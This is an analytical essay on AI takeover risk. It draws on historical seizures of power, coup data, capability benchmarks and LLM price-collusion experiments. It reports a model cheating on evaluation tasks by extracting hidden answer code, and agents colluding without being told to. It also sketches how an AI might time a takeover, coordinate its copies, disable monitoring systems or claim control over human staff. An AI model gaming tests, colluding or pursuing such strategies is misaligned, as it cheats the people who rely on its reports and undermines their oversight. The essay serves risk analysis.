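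After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March, less than eight weeks after Hitler took office, parliament voted by 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, with Nazi stormtroopers in and around the chamber. The act let the cabinet make laws on its own, even laws that broke the constitution.

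The act gave Hitler the legal power to abolish every other party, which he did by July. His takeover could still have been reversed for a while, since Hindenburg could dismiss a chancellor and the army could have enforced the dismissal. That possibility ended in August 1934, when Hindenburg died, Hitler took over his powers and the soldiers swore personal loyalty to Hitler. After that, it took foreign armies to remove the regime. Judged only by its vote, the party was losing influence in late 1932. Hitler gained power soon afterward because a few men who thought they were using him made him chancellor.

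### Augustus and the Senate

In Rome the fighting came before the gradual legal changes. Octavian, Julius Caesar's adopted son, defeated Mark Antony and Cleopatra at Actium in 31 BC, and by the end of the next year no rival had an army that could challenge his. In 27 BC he formally handed his powers back to the Senate, which returned many of them. It gave him the provinces where most of the legions were stationed, at first for ten years, and named him Augustus. In 23 BC he received the powers of a tribune for life, along with authority over other governors. He received the title "father of his country" in 2 BC.

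Augustus was already the strongest man in Rome, and these grants made his position look normal. Each was small and legal enough that a senator had little reason to risk his life opposing it. When Augustus died in AD 14, few Romans were old enough to remember the republic. The Senate had an unusual opportunity to restore it in AD 41, after officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula. Senators debated doing so, but the guard had already chosen Caligula's uncle Claudius. The republic's institutions still existed but no longer had any soldiers, and the senators gave in within about a day.

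### How the British Crown lost power without a seizure

After 1689, British monarchs lost most of their power to Parliament without any comparable event, although William of Orange had invaded England and driven out James II the year before. The Bill of Rights of 1689 stopped the Crown from suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. As king, William could still choose his ministers and run foreign policy. But he and his successors needed money for wars, so they had to call Parliament every year, and they found it easier to govern through ministers whom Parliament would support. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708.

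Between 1783 and 1834, the British Crown gradually lost the ability to choose a government against Parliament's wishes. George III dismissed a government he disliked in December 1783, and his choice of prime minister, William Pitt, won the election that followed. William IV also dismissed a government he disliked, in November 1834, but his new prime minister failed to win a majority and resigned within months, and the king had to take the old government back. No single event between those dates removed the Crown's power, and the kings had agreed to most of the steps that weakened it. This is close to the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, although here the power passed to other people rather than to AI systems.

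### Earlier attempts that failed

All four seizures followed an earlier attempt that failed. In the mid-seventh century, the mayor Grimoald put a boy, probably his own son, on the throne, and rival Franks captured and executed Grimoald. The East India Company went to war with the Mughals in 1686 to get better terms of trade, lost, and had to apologize and pay a fine. Hitler tried to seize power in Munich in 1923 and went to prison. Julius Caesar became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and senators stabbed him to death about a month later.

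This fits Barak's expectation that failures would come before a catastrophe. But the warnings did not save the people who received them. The Mughal emperor let the Company go back to trading, presumably because the trade was valuable, and Hitler was out of prison before the end of 1924. Those who wanted power learned from the failures. Hitler decided to take office legally, and Augustus avoided the title of dictator. A later AI system might also learn from an earlier one's failure, for instance by reading about it in its training data.

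### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides better evidence of how often people act too soon than four well-known cases, which can't show frequency. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They started from 14 earlier datasets, checked doubtful cases against news archives, and found 457 attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded and 230 failed.

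Other counts give similar success rates. *Coups and regimes*, an analysis based on a later version of the same data, finds 245 successes in 491 attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses broader definitions, lists 443 successful and 352 failed attempts between 1945 and 2023 (about 56% successful). The exact numbers will change, since Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions in August 2026.

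These figures count against the claim that nobody attempts a takeover before success is assured. Plotters who fail may face prison or death, yet about half of those who act do fail. If they judged their odds correctly, many of them must have acted with an even chance or worse, and even if they misjudged them, success was far from certain. Plotters can have good reasons not to wait for certainty, because a plot becomes harder to hide as more people join it, and an officer who expects the secret police to arrest him next week has little to lose, which lowers his attempt threshold.

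Plotters are still selective. *Coups and regimes* reports attempts in only about 4% of more than 12,000 country-years (one country in one year), and argues that people act mainly when they think they have a good chance. The success rate also doesn't count those who decided to wait. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The data would look the same even if a hundred officers waited for better odds for every one who acted.

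They also excluded 52 candidate cases as "self-coups", in which rulers seize extra power for themselves. Hitler's use of the Enabling Act would fall into this group. These cases may be more worrying, because *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of events from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders who extend their rule from inside office tend to last longer than those whom coups bring to power. Holding office for seven days is also far from having control that nobody can reverse. So the data support the hope that some AI systems would try too early and fail, especially if they expect to be replaced, but the many failed coups don't rule out a system that waits.

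### Rulers whom nobody can remove any longer

Regime insiders overthrow dictators more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identified how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

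Svolik explains this with a model from his earlier paper, *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). A dictator starts out needing allies, such as generals and party leaders, and would like to take some of their power. No court can make him keep his promises, so only the threat of a rebellion restrains him. But a rebellion may fail, and the allies often can't see exactly what he is doing, so they may let a small power grab pass. If he gets away with several, he can become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Svolik expects this to be rare but to happen in all kinds of dictatorship.

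An example with invented numbers shows why small grabs work. Suppose a rebellion by a dictator's allies has a 70% chance of success. Success would restore all the power they had, and failure would leave them with none. If the dictator takes 5% of their power, they keep 95% by accepting the loss and only 70% on average by rebelling, so they accept it. Each grab also makes the next rebellion less likely to succeed. If the allies saw from the start that the grabs would continue until they had nothing left, they would rebel at once, because a 70% chance of keeping their power is better than certainly losing it. A slow accumulation of power is therefore most dangerous when nobody can tell where it is heading.

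Dictatorships have their own version of Before and After. Historians distinguish Stalin before the purges of the 1930s, when colleagues could still restrain him, from Stalin afterwards, when he could decide the fate of any Soviet official. The two periods need not be divided by a single act, and a dictator's allies may discover that they have passed the point of no return only when they try to rebel. Established autocrats usually lose power in some way other than a rebellion by their allies. Stalin, for example, died of a stroke, and foreign armies overthrew Saddam Hussein.

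The 68% figure excludes dictators who died naturally in office or left under constitutional rules. Established autocrats are especially likely to die in office, so the figure doesn't measure how often allies stop a dictator in time. Svolik's finding about institutions is a better reason for optimism. Ruling councils and committees that meet regularly under fixed rules make it easier for allies to notice a grab for power, and they prevent rebellions caused by misunderstandings. Regular inspection of what AI systems control might help people in a similar way, as long as somebody can still act on the results.

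Timoneda and his colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that dictators concentrate power in large, rapid steps after a failed coup. They then know who their enemies are and have an excuse to act. If people are in the ruler's position, this is encouraging, because a failed AI takeover could lead to much tighter controls on AI. But if AI systems already run much of the economy, people who tried and failed to shut them down might end up with less control than before.

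### Coups as coordination games

A coup can succeed with very few soldiers or fail despite the support of most generals. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each player mainly wants to make the same choice as the others. Singh draws on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. In his account, most officers care more about ending up on the winning side than about which side is right, because backing the loser can be fatal and a battle within the army would be a disaster for everyone.

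The plotters therefore have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Orbach explains that announcing victory on the radio can make it true, because officers who believe the announcement stop resisting. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers. They can do much of the convincing in a meeting, where a few confident speakers support the coup and everyone else, unsure of the others, stays silent.

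Support from high-ranking officers is not enough for a coup to succeed, though. In August 1991 opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms held him captive for three days and then gave up, even though every high-level officer supported them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Announcing a takeover on state television is not enough either. Soldiers in Benin did so on 7 December 2025, but the government was back in charge a day later, as allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports. Officers in nearby Guinea-Bissau had succeeded about a week earlier.

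Singh's account gives some historical support to the models of Granovetter and Kuran, in which small changes in expectations can change how a whole crowd acts. It also suggests that a decisive opportunity could appear without any change in the two sides' weapons or numbers, so an outside observer who measured only those would probably miss it.

AI systems might coordinate more easily than officers in a coup. Copies of one model may be able to predict what the others will choose, while officers in separate barracks have to listen to the radio and guess. People would also have to judge who was in control. Staff at a power company or a data centre could receive orders from an AI system that claimed to be in charge already, and would have to decide whether to believe it. A trustworthy way to find out who is still resisting could help them as much as extra force.

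### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A newcomer may not need to be stronger than everyone else combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that small groups with fairly modest advantages in technology and strategy have taken over large regions. He was replying to the view that an AI system could take over the world only if it started with a lot of power or grew much faster than everyone else for a while.

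Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, the following year, inflicting heavy losses, but he found shelter in Tlaxcala, where people were already thinking of rebelling against them, and organized a general uprising. In the final assault of 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa and Malacca.

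By these figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's army. The battle is better described as a large coalition of Mexican peoples defeating its old enemy with some Spanish help than as a tiny force conquering an empire. The second description is better for what came afterwards, because the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join, since they knew what the Aztecs were like and did not know how many more Spaniards would follow.

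Disease is the other common explanation. Smallpox struck Mexico in 1520, killed people on every side and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Given the epidemics, one critic thought it very unlikely that the Spanish won mainly through military technology. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, or helped Europeans conquer Africa or Asia at that time, so it was probably a contributing factor and not the main one. The critic replied that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, not conquered civilizations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. This is a strong reply, since without Afonso both remaining cases involve epidemics. But disease alone doesn't explain how so few Spaniards came to rule the survivors, including their own allies.

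Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall view. His cases show that comparing total strength can mislead when the stronger side is divided, but not how often a small force wins. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four are known to have reached Mexico alive.

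### Limits of the comparison with AI

Pepin, Clive, Hitler and Augustus are famous because they succeeded. Ministers who gained influence for thirty years and then retired, and trading companies that never conquered anyone, were probably far more common, but they are much less likely to appear in a list of historical parallels. Slow transfers such as the Crown's are also hard to count because they have no date. These cases show that a slow shift of power sometimes ends in a seizure and sometimes doesn't need one, but we cannot use them to estimate the probability of either.

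Human lifespans also limit how long people can wait to seize power and how long they can hold it. A sixty-year-old general who waits twenty years for better odds will probably never make his attempt, and even the most secure autocrat eventually dies, giving others a chance to undo his work. An AI system has no natural lifespan, but the prospect of being replaced could similarly push it to act sooner.

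Finally, none of these people could copy themselves. Pepin needed nobles and bishops, Clive needed Mir Jafar, and Cortés needed Tlaxcala. These allies all had their own interests and could have refused. The Soviet plotters of 1991 gave up after troops in Moscow refused to storm the parliament. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself might fill many of these roles, and would then need the agreement of far fewer people or rival systems.

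## Measurements of AI progress: smooth trends and local jumps

If one AI system's abilities jumped, it might gain an advantage over everyone else like the one that horses and steel swords gave Pizarro over the Incas, who had never faced them. This probably wouldn't happen if all AI systems improved steadily and at about the same pace. Researchers argued about which was more likely long before they had much data on AI progress.

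In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had, with many people inventing and improving technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, driven by a single system that improved itself.

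Ten years later, in "Takeoff speeds", Christiano defended a view closer to Hanson's. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, people will have built slightly worse ones and put them to work, so the world will already be changing very fast. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and world output now grows by about 3%. AI Impacts lists this definition alongside Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could therefore be a moderate one in Bostrom's.

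Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In a 2021 reply, Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. He also rejected Christiano's picture of the opposing view, in which growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% a year. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI system killed everyone within seconds.

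*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that economic growth may be a poor guide to AI progress, even if AI improves smoothly. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and that part triples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 5% in the first year and 9% in the second, which would look like an ordinary boom. In the fifth year, it grows by 86%. A decisive opportunity could arrive before growth looked very unusual.

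Progress can also be continuous but very fast. Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at the scale of a millimetre but dangerously steep.

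### A fairly smooth index

Researchers can now check part of this disagreement against data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines results from dozens of tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, using models evaluated on several of the same tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, which charts the index, the scale is otherwise arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds data.

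In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, in nearly a straight line. The rate for models without such reasoning was about 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which split the data at April 2024, found a rate of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

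In Epoch's table, 17 models set a new record between February 2024 and June 2026, and the record passed from one company to another nine times. No record since the end of 2024 beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. Some margins were too small to be strong evidence that the new model was better. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval for each model is about six points wide.

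This is fairly good evidence that no company's released models have been far ahead, at least in general ability. But the nine changes make the race look a little more even than it was, because OpenAI held the record for about four fifths of that time.

The index's one clear jump came between June and December 2024, when the record rose from 130 to almost 143, about two years' progress at the older rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. For three of them, the best fit was separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which came from tests that give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch points out that the three accelerating measures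 mostly cover mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because a computer can check their answers.

About four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. R1 scored three points above OpenAI's o1-mini, which had set the record in September, though OpenAI had by then released the stronger o1. OpenAI made the jump in capability first, but rivals could copy the general method within months.

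### Sudden gains on single tests

Progress on individual tests often looks much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same standard software around it.

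Over roughly those six months, the record on Epoch's index rose from about 159 to 167. The trend line for early September was at 165, with a 90% range from 162 to 171, so Astra's overall score was unremarkable. An index can hide such a jump because each test has little weight. If a model went from 0 to 60% on one of forty tests and didn't change on the others, its simple average would rise by only 1.5 points. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but it also combines many abilities into one number.

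The choice of measure can also create a jump. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran inside special software that rival developers could not use. Comparing that figure with the March score would count 37 points that came from the software as progress in the model.

Steady improvement at individual steps also produces sudden jumps in success on long tasks. Suppose a simulated attack on a computer network has 32 steps, and a model must get every step right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it completes about 52%. The per-step rate and the completion rate are both accurate measures of progress, but the completion rate is more relevant to someone defending the network.

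The 32-step attack is a real test called The Last Ones. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it alongside a larger set of shorter hacking tasks, which AISI rates by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

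AISI doesn't know whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI couldn't measure whether it could handle even longer tasks. The pace can also change between releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

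AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had failed every time.

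Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the attackers: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Most real networks are also larger and messier. Even so, a model that failed every attempt and one that succeeded every time were only two months apart, and the people who built the test had not expected that jump.

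### Work that a computer can't check

Several newer results suggest that abilities are improving unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

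The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even on tasks with checkable answers, researchers have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR found that its estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts, so researchers could infer quite different rates of progress from the same runs.

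In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam says that automatically scored tests leave out much of the messiness of real work.

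His criticism applies to a takeover, which would also be messy. But it applies less to hacking, where a computer can often confirm that an attack has worked. An AI system may therefore become superhuman at breaking into networks while it is still mediocre at deciding what to do inside them.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Even without a jump, one developer could get far enough ahead to take over. Kokotajlo argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. In the early twentieth century, a country about thirty years ahead of its enemies in technology would have had an enormous military advantage. If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would mean the same technological distance, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months would.

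One weakness of the analogy is that technology needs a supporting economy. If the German army of 1939 had found itself in 1910, it would soon have run short of fuel, parts and foreign supplies. Kokotajlo's argument also fails if secrets start leaking ten or more times as fast as before, because rivals could then catch up sooner. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

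The basic arithmetic doesn't depend on the historical analogy. If capability doubles every D weeks and one developer is L weeks ahead, its capability is larger than its rival's by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If capability doubles every 16 weeks, an AI system with an eight-week lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable. If capability translated directly into power, and the decisiveness of the conflict were 1, the leader's chance of beating its rival would be 59% in the first case and 94% in the second. But a model that can finish tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as strong in a conflict.

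Recent leads seem to be about this long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, it scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched 11 weeks earlier. By that measure, Anthropic's model was about level with GPT-6 Astra. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 11 weeks. These are OpenAI's own figures for one test, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so the true lead could easily be different.

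Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. AISI puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the best models have also been improving faster. When capability doubled every eight months, a lag of six to ten months meant that the leaders could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So the lag can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same or grows, which is the situation Kokotajlo's argument requires.

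Public scores may also leave out the most capable models, because developers use new models internally before releasing them and never release some at all. OpenAI, for example, abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. At 14 index points a year, a company that kept its best model private for three months would have a model 3.5 points ahead of its public score. That is more than any of the margins by which a model has set a new record since the end of 2024. Outsiders can't tell whether a rival has an equally good private model. Developers and governments that want to know whether a decisive lead is forming would need to measure models before release.

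### A software intelligence explosion

A lead of a few months would matter most if progress suddenly became much faster. This could happen through a software intelligence explosion, a form of the recursive self-improvement that Barak takes seriously. AI systems would keep improving the algorithms and training methods behind AI, even if nobody built more chips. Whether this process speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

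Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and its output rises in proportion to the efficiency of its software. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long, so if the first doubling took four months, the whole series would finish within 14 months unless another resource ran out first. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and there is no explosion. The result depends heavily on r, which researchers can estimate only roughly, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the process whatever r is.

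Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. The philosopher Will MacAskill's best guess is that such an explosion would produce three to five years of progress.

That is less dramatic than the overnight leap in some takeover stories, but still very large. At Epoch's recent rate, three to five years of progress is 42 to 70 index points. Claude Fable 5 scores 36 points higher than GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. If one company went through such an explosion while its rivals made no progress, it could end up at least as far ahead of them as Fable 5 is of GPT-4. If a rival followed eight weeks later, the gap might be that large only briefly, and the important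 question would be what the leading systems could do in those weeks.

There are signs of feedback from AI to AI research, but these are weaker than an explosion would require. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Both findings can be true. If AI makes research twice as fast and that factor stays at two, a 16-week doubling time falls to eight weeks and remains there, whereas an explosion requires the factor to keep rising.

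thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has also said GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The threshold concerns what the model could do, so meeting it doesn't show how much the model is speeding up OpenAI's research. METR's results on judgement suggest one possible limit on that speedup. If models can write and run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running, people will still limit the pace, though they may not notice this limit weakening until progress has already sped up.

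### Would a jump in one skill be enough?

To take over, an AI system might need more than the hacking and biological weapons that Barak mentions. It might also have to run copies of itself without its developer's help, persuade or pay people, and plan over long periods against opponents who adapt. Biological weapons could help it destroy its opponents, but if it meant to do without people altogether, it would also need to control factories and power stations to keep its data centres running.

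These abilities are all changing, but at different rates. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and that models were getting better at self-replication. Computer use has been improving more slowly than hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

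If a takeover requires every one of several abilities, a jump in one doesn't help much. Suppose it requires success at hacking, winning human help and long-term planning, and a system has a 20% chance at each (these numbers are invented). Its overall chance is 0.8%. If its chance at hacking jumps to 95%, the overall chance is still only 3.8%. Barak's hope that different skills will arrive at different times is reasonable under these conditions, because people would see a system that excelled at hacking but failed at the rest.

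But one ability can sometimes substitute for another. A system that is exceptionally good at hacking could steal money and pay people, or steal computing power and run more copies of itself. It might also disable the AI systems meant to report it. In the example, if better hacking also raised the other two chances to 60%, the overall chance would be 34%.

General ability also makes large gaps between a model's skills less likely to last. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes benchmark scores as well correlated, even across domains, so a model that does well in one domain usually does well in others. This is a reason not to rely for long on a model lacking a particular skill. It also means that rivals with similar general ability will probably acquire a new skill soon after the leader does, as DeepSeek did with reasoning.

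Defenders can use some of the same abilities, but they have to act quickly. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. Help Net Security reports that the centre's deputy technology chief expected open models with similar hacking skills during 2027. That gives defenders some months to prepare for attackers in general, but no time to prepare for a system that already has these skills and that its developer can't control.

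A jump in a system's ability to do AI research would be the hardest to contain, because the system could use that skill to improve most of its others. Some work, such as building robots or testing a new germ in a laboratory, would still take time. People would have longer to respond if the system needed that work done before it could take over than if it needed only computers and the people who already work with them.

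## Experiments on whether AI systems collude, protect or report one another

A jump in one AI system's skills would matter less if other AI systems reliably reported or resisted a defector. The models of deterrence had to assume how AI systems would treat one another, but researchers can test some of this in the laboratory by putting several systems into a market or a shared workplace. These experiments bear on whether AI systems can coordinate without instructions, whether it matters that they come from different developers, and whether they tell people about each other's misconduct.

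*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, systems have the same goal but fail to achieve it together, as when two self-driving cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. People would usually like to avoid all three, but some conflict between AI systems may protect people from a takeover, while collusion makes one easier.

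### High prices without an agreement

Most of this research is about prices, because economists can calculate what prices competition and monopoly should produce. A seller can win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals. If every seller keeps doing this, prices fall to the competitive level, where none of them gains by changing its price alone. If they all avoid undercutting each other, they can charge as much as a monopolist would. They can do this without discussing it, as long as each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own.

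Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximize its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival also being an AI system. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two prompts, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. Prices were higher with the prompt that simply repeated the importance of profit than with the one that noted that lower prices usually sell more.

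To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes partway through a simulation with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it did without the sentence. In February 2026 they did 21 more runs with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so two years of progress had not removed the tendency to price above the competitive level.

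These agents did what their owners had asked, at the expense of customers, so the experiment is good evidence that AI systems can coordinate without communicating, but not that they would do so against the people they serve.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market between them without being told to. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sellers weren't very good at colluding, though, since overall profits were lower for those that did it more often.

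How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements. An agent that read the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high against a copy of itself. An agent that saw only a summary of its own profits, and chose a range of possible prices once every 25 periods, moved towards competition. High prices can also arise without any reasoning about rivals. UCB, a simple learning algorithm that uses no language, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself, although most other standard algorithms ended up competing.

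### Mixing models from different developers

Systems from rival developers might restrain one another better than copies of one model do. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a market with four firms, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

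Each of the four firms in this market earns 0.20 per period if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, and 0.08 if they all charge the competitive price of 1.33. A firm that drops its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If the others then start a price war that reduces everyone's profit to 0.08, the firm earns 0.12 less per period than it did at the monopoly price, so a war lasting two periods more than cancels the gain.

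Lee measures collusion with the index

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The measure is 0 when firms earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. It can fall below 0 if prices are so low that firms lose money, or so high that customers stop buying.

| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Average index when each model plays only copies | Runs in which prices settled |
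|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | – | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | – | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | – | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
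| 1 of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

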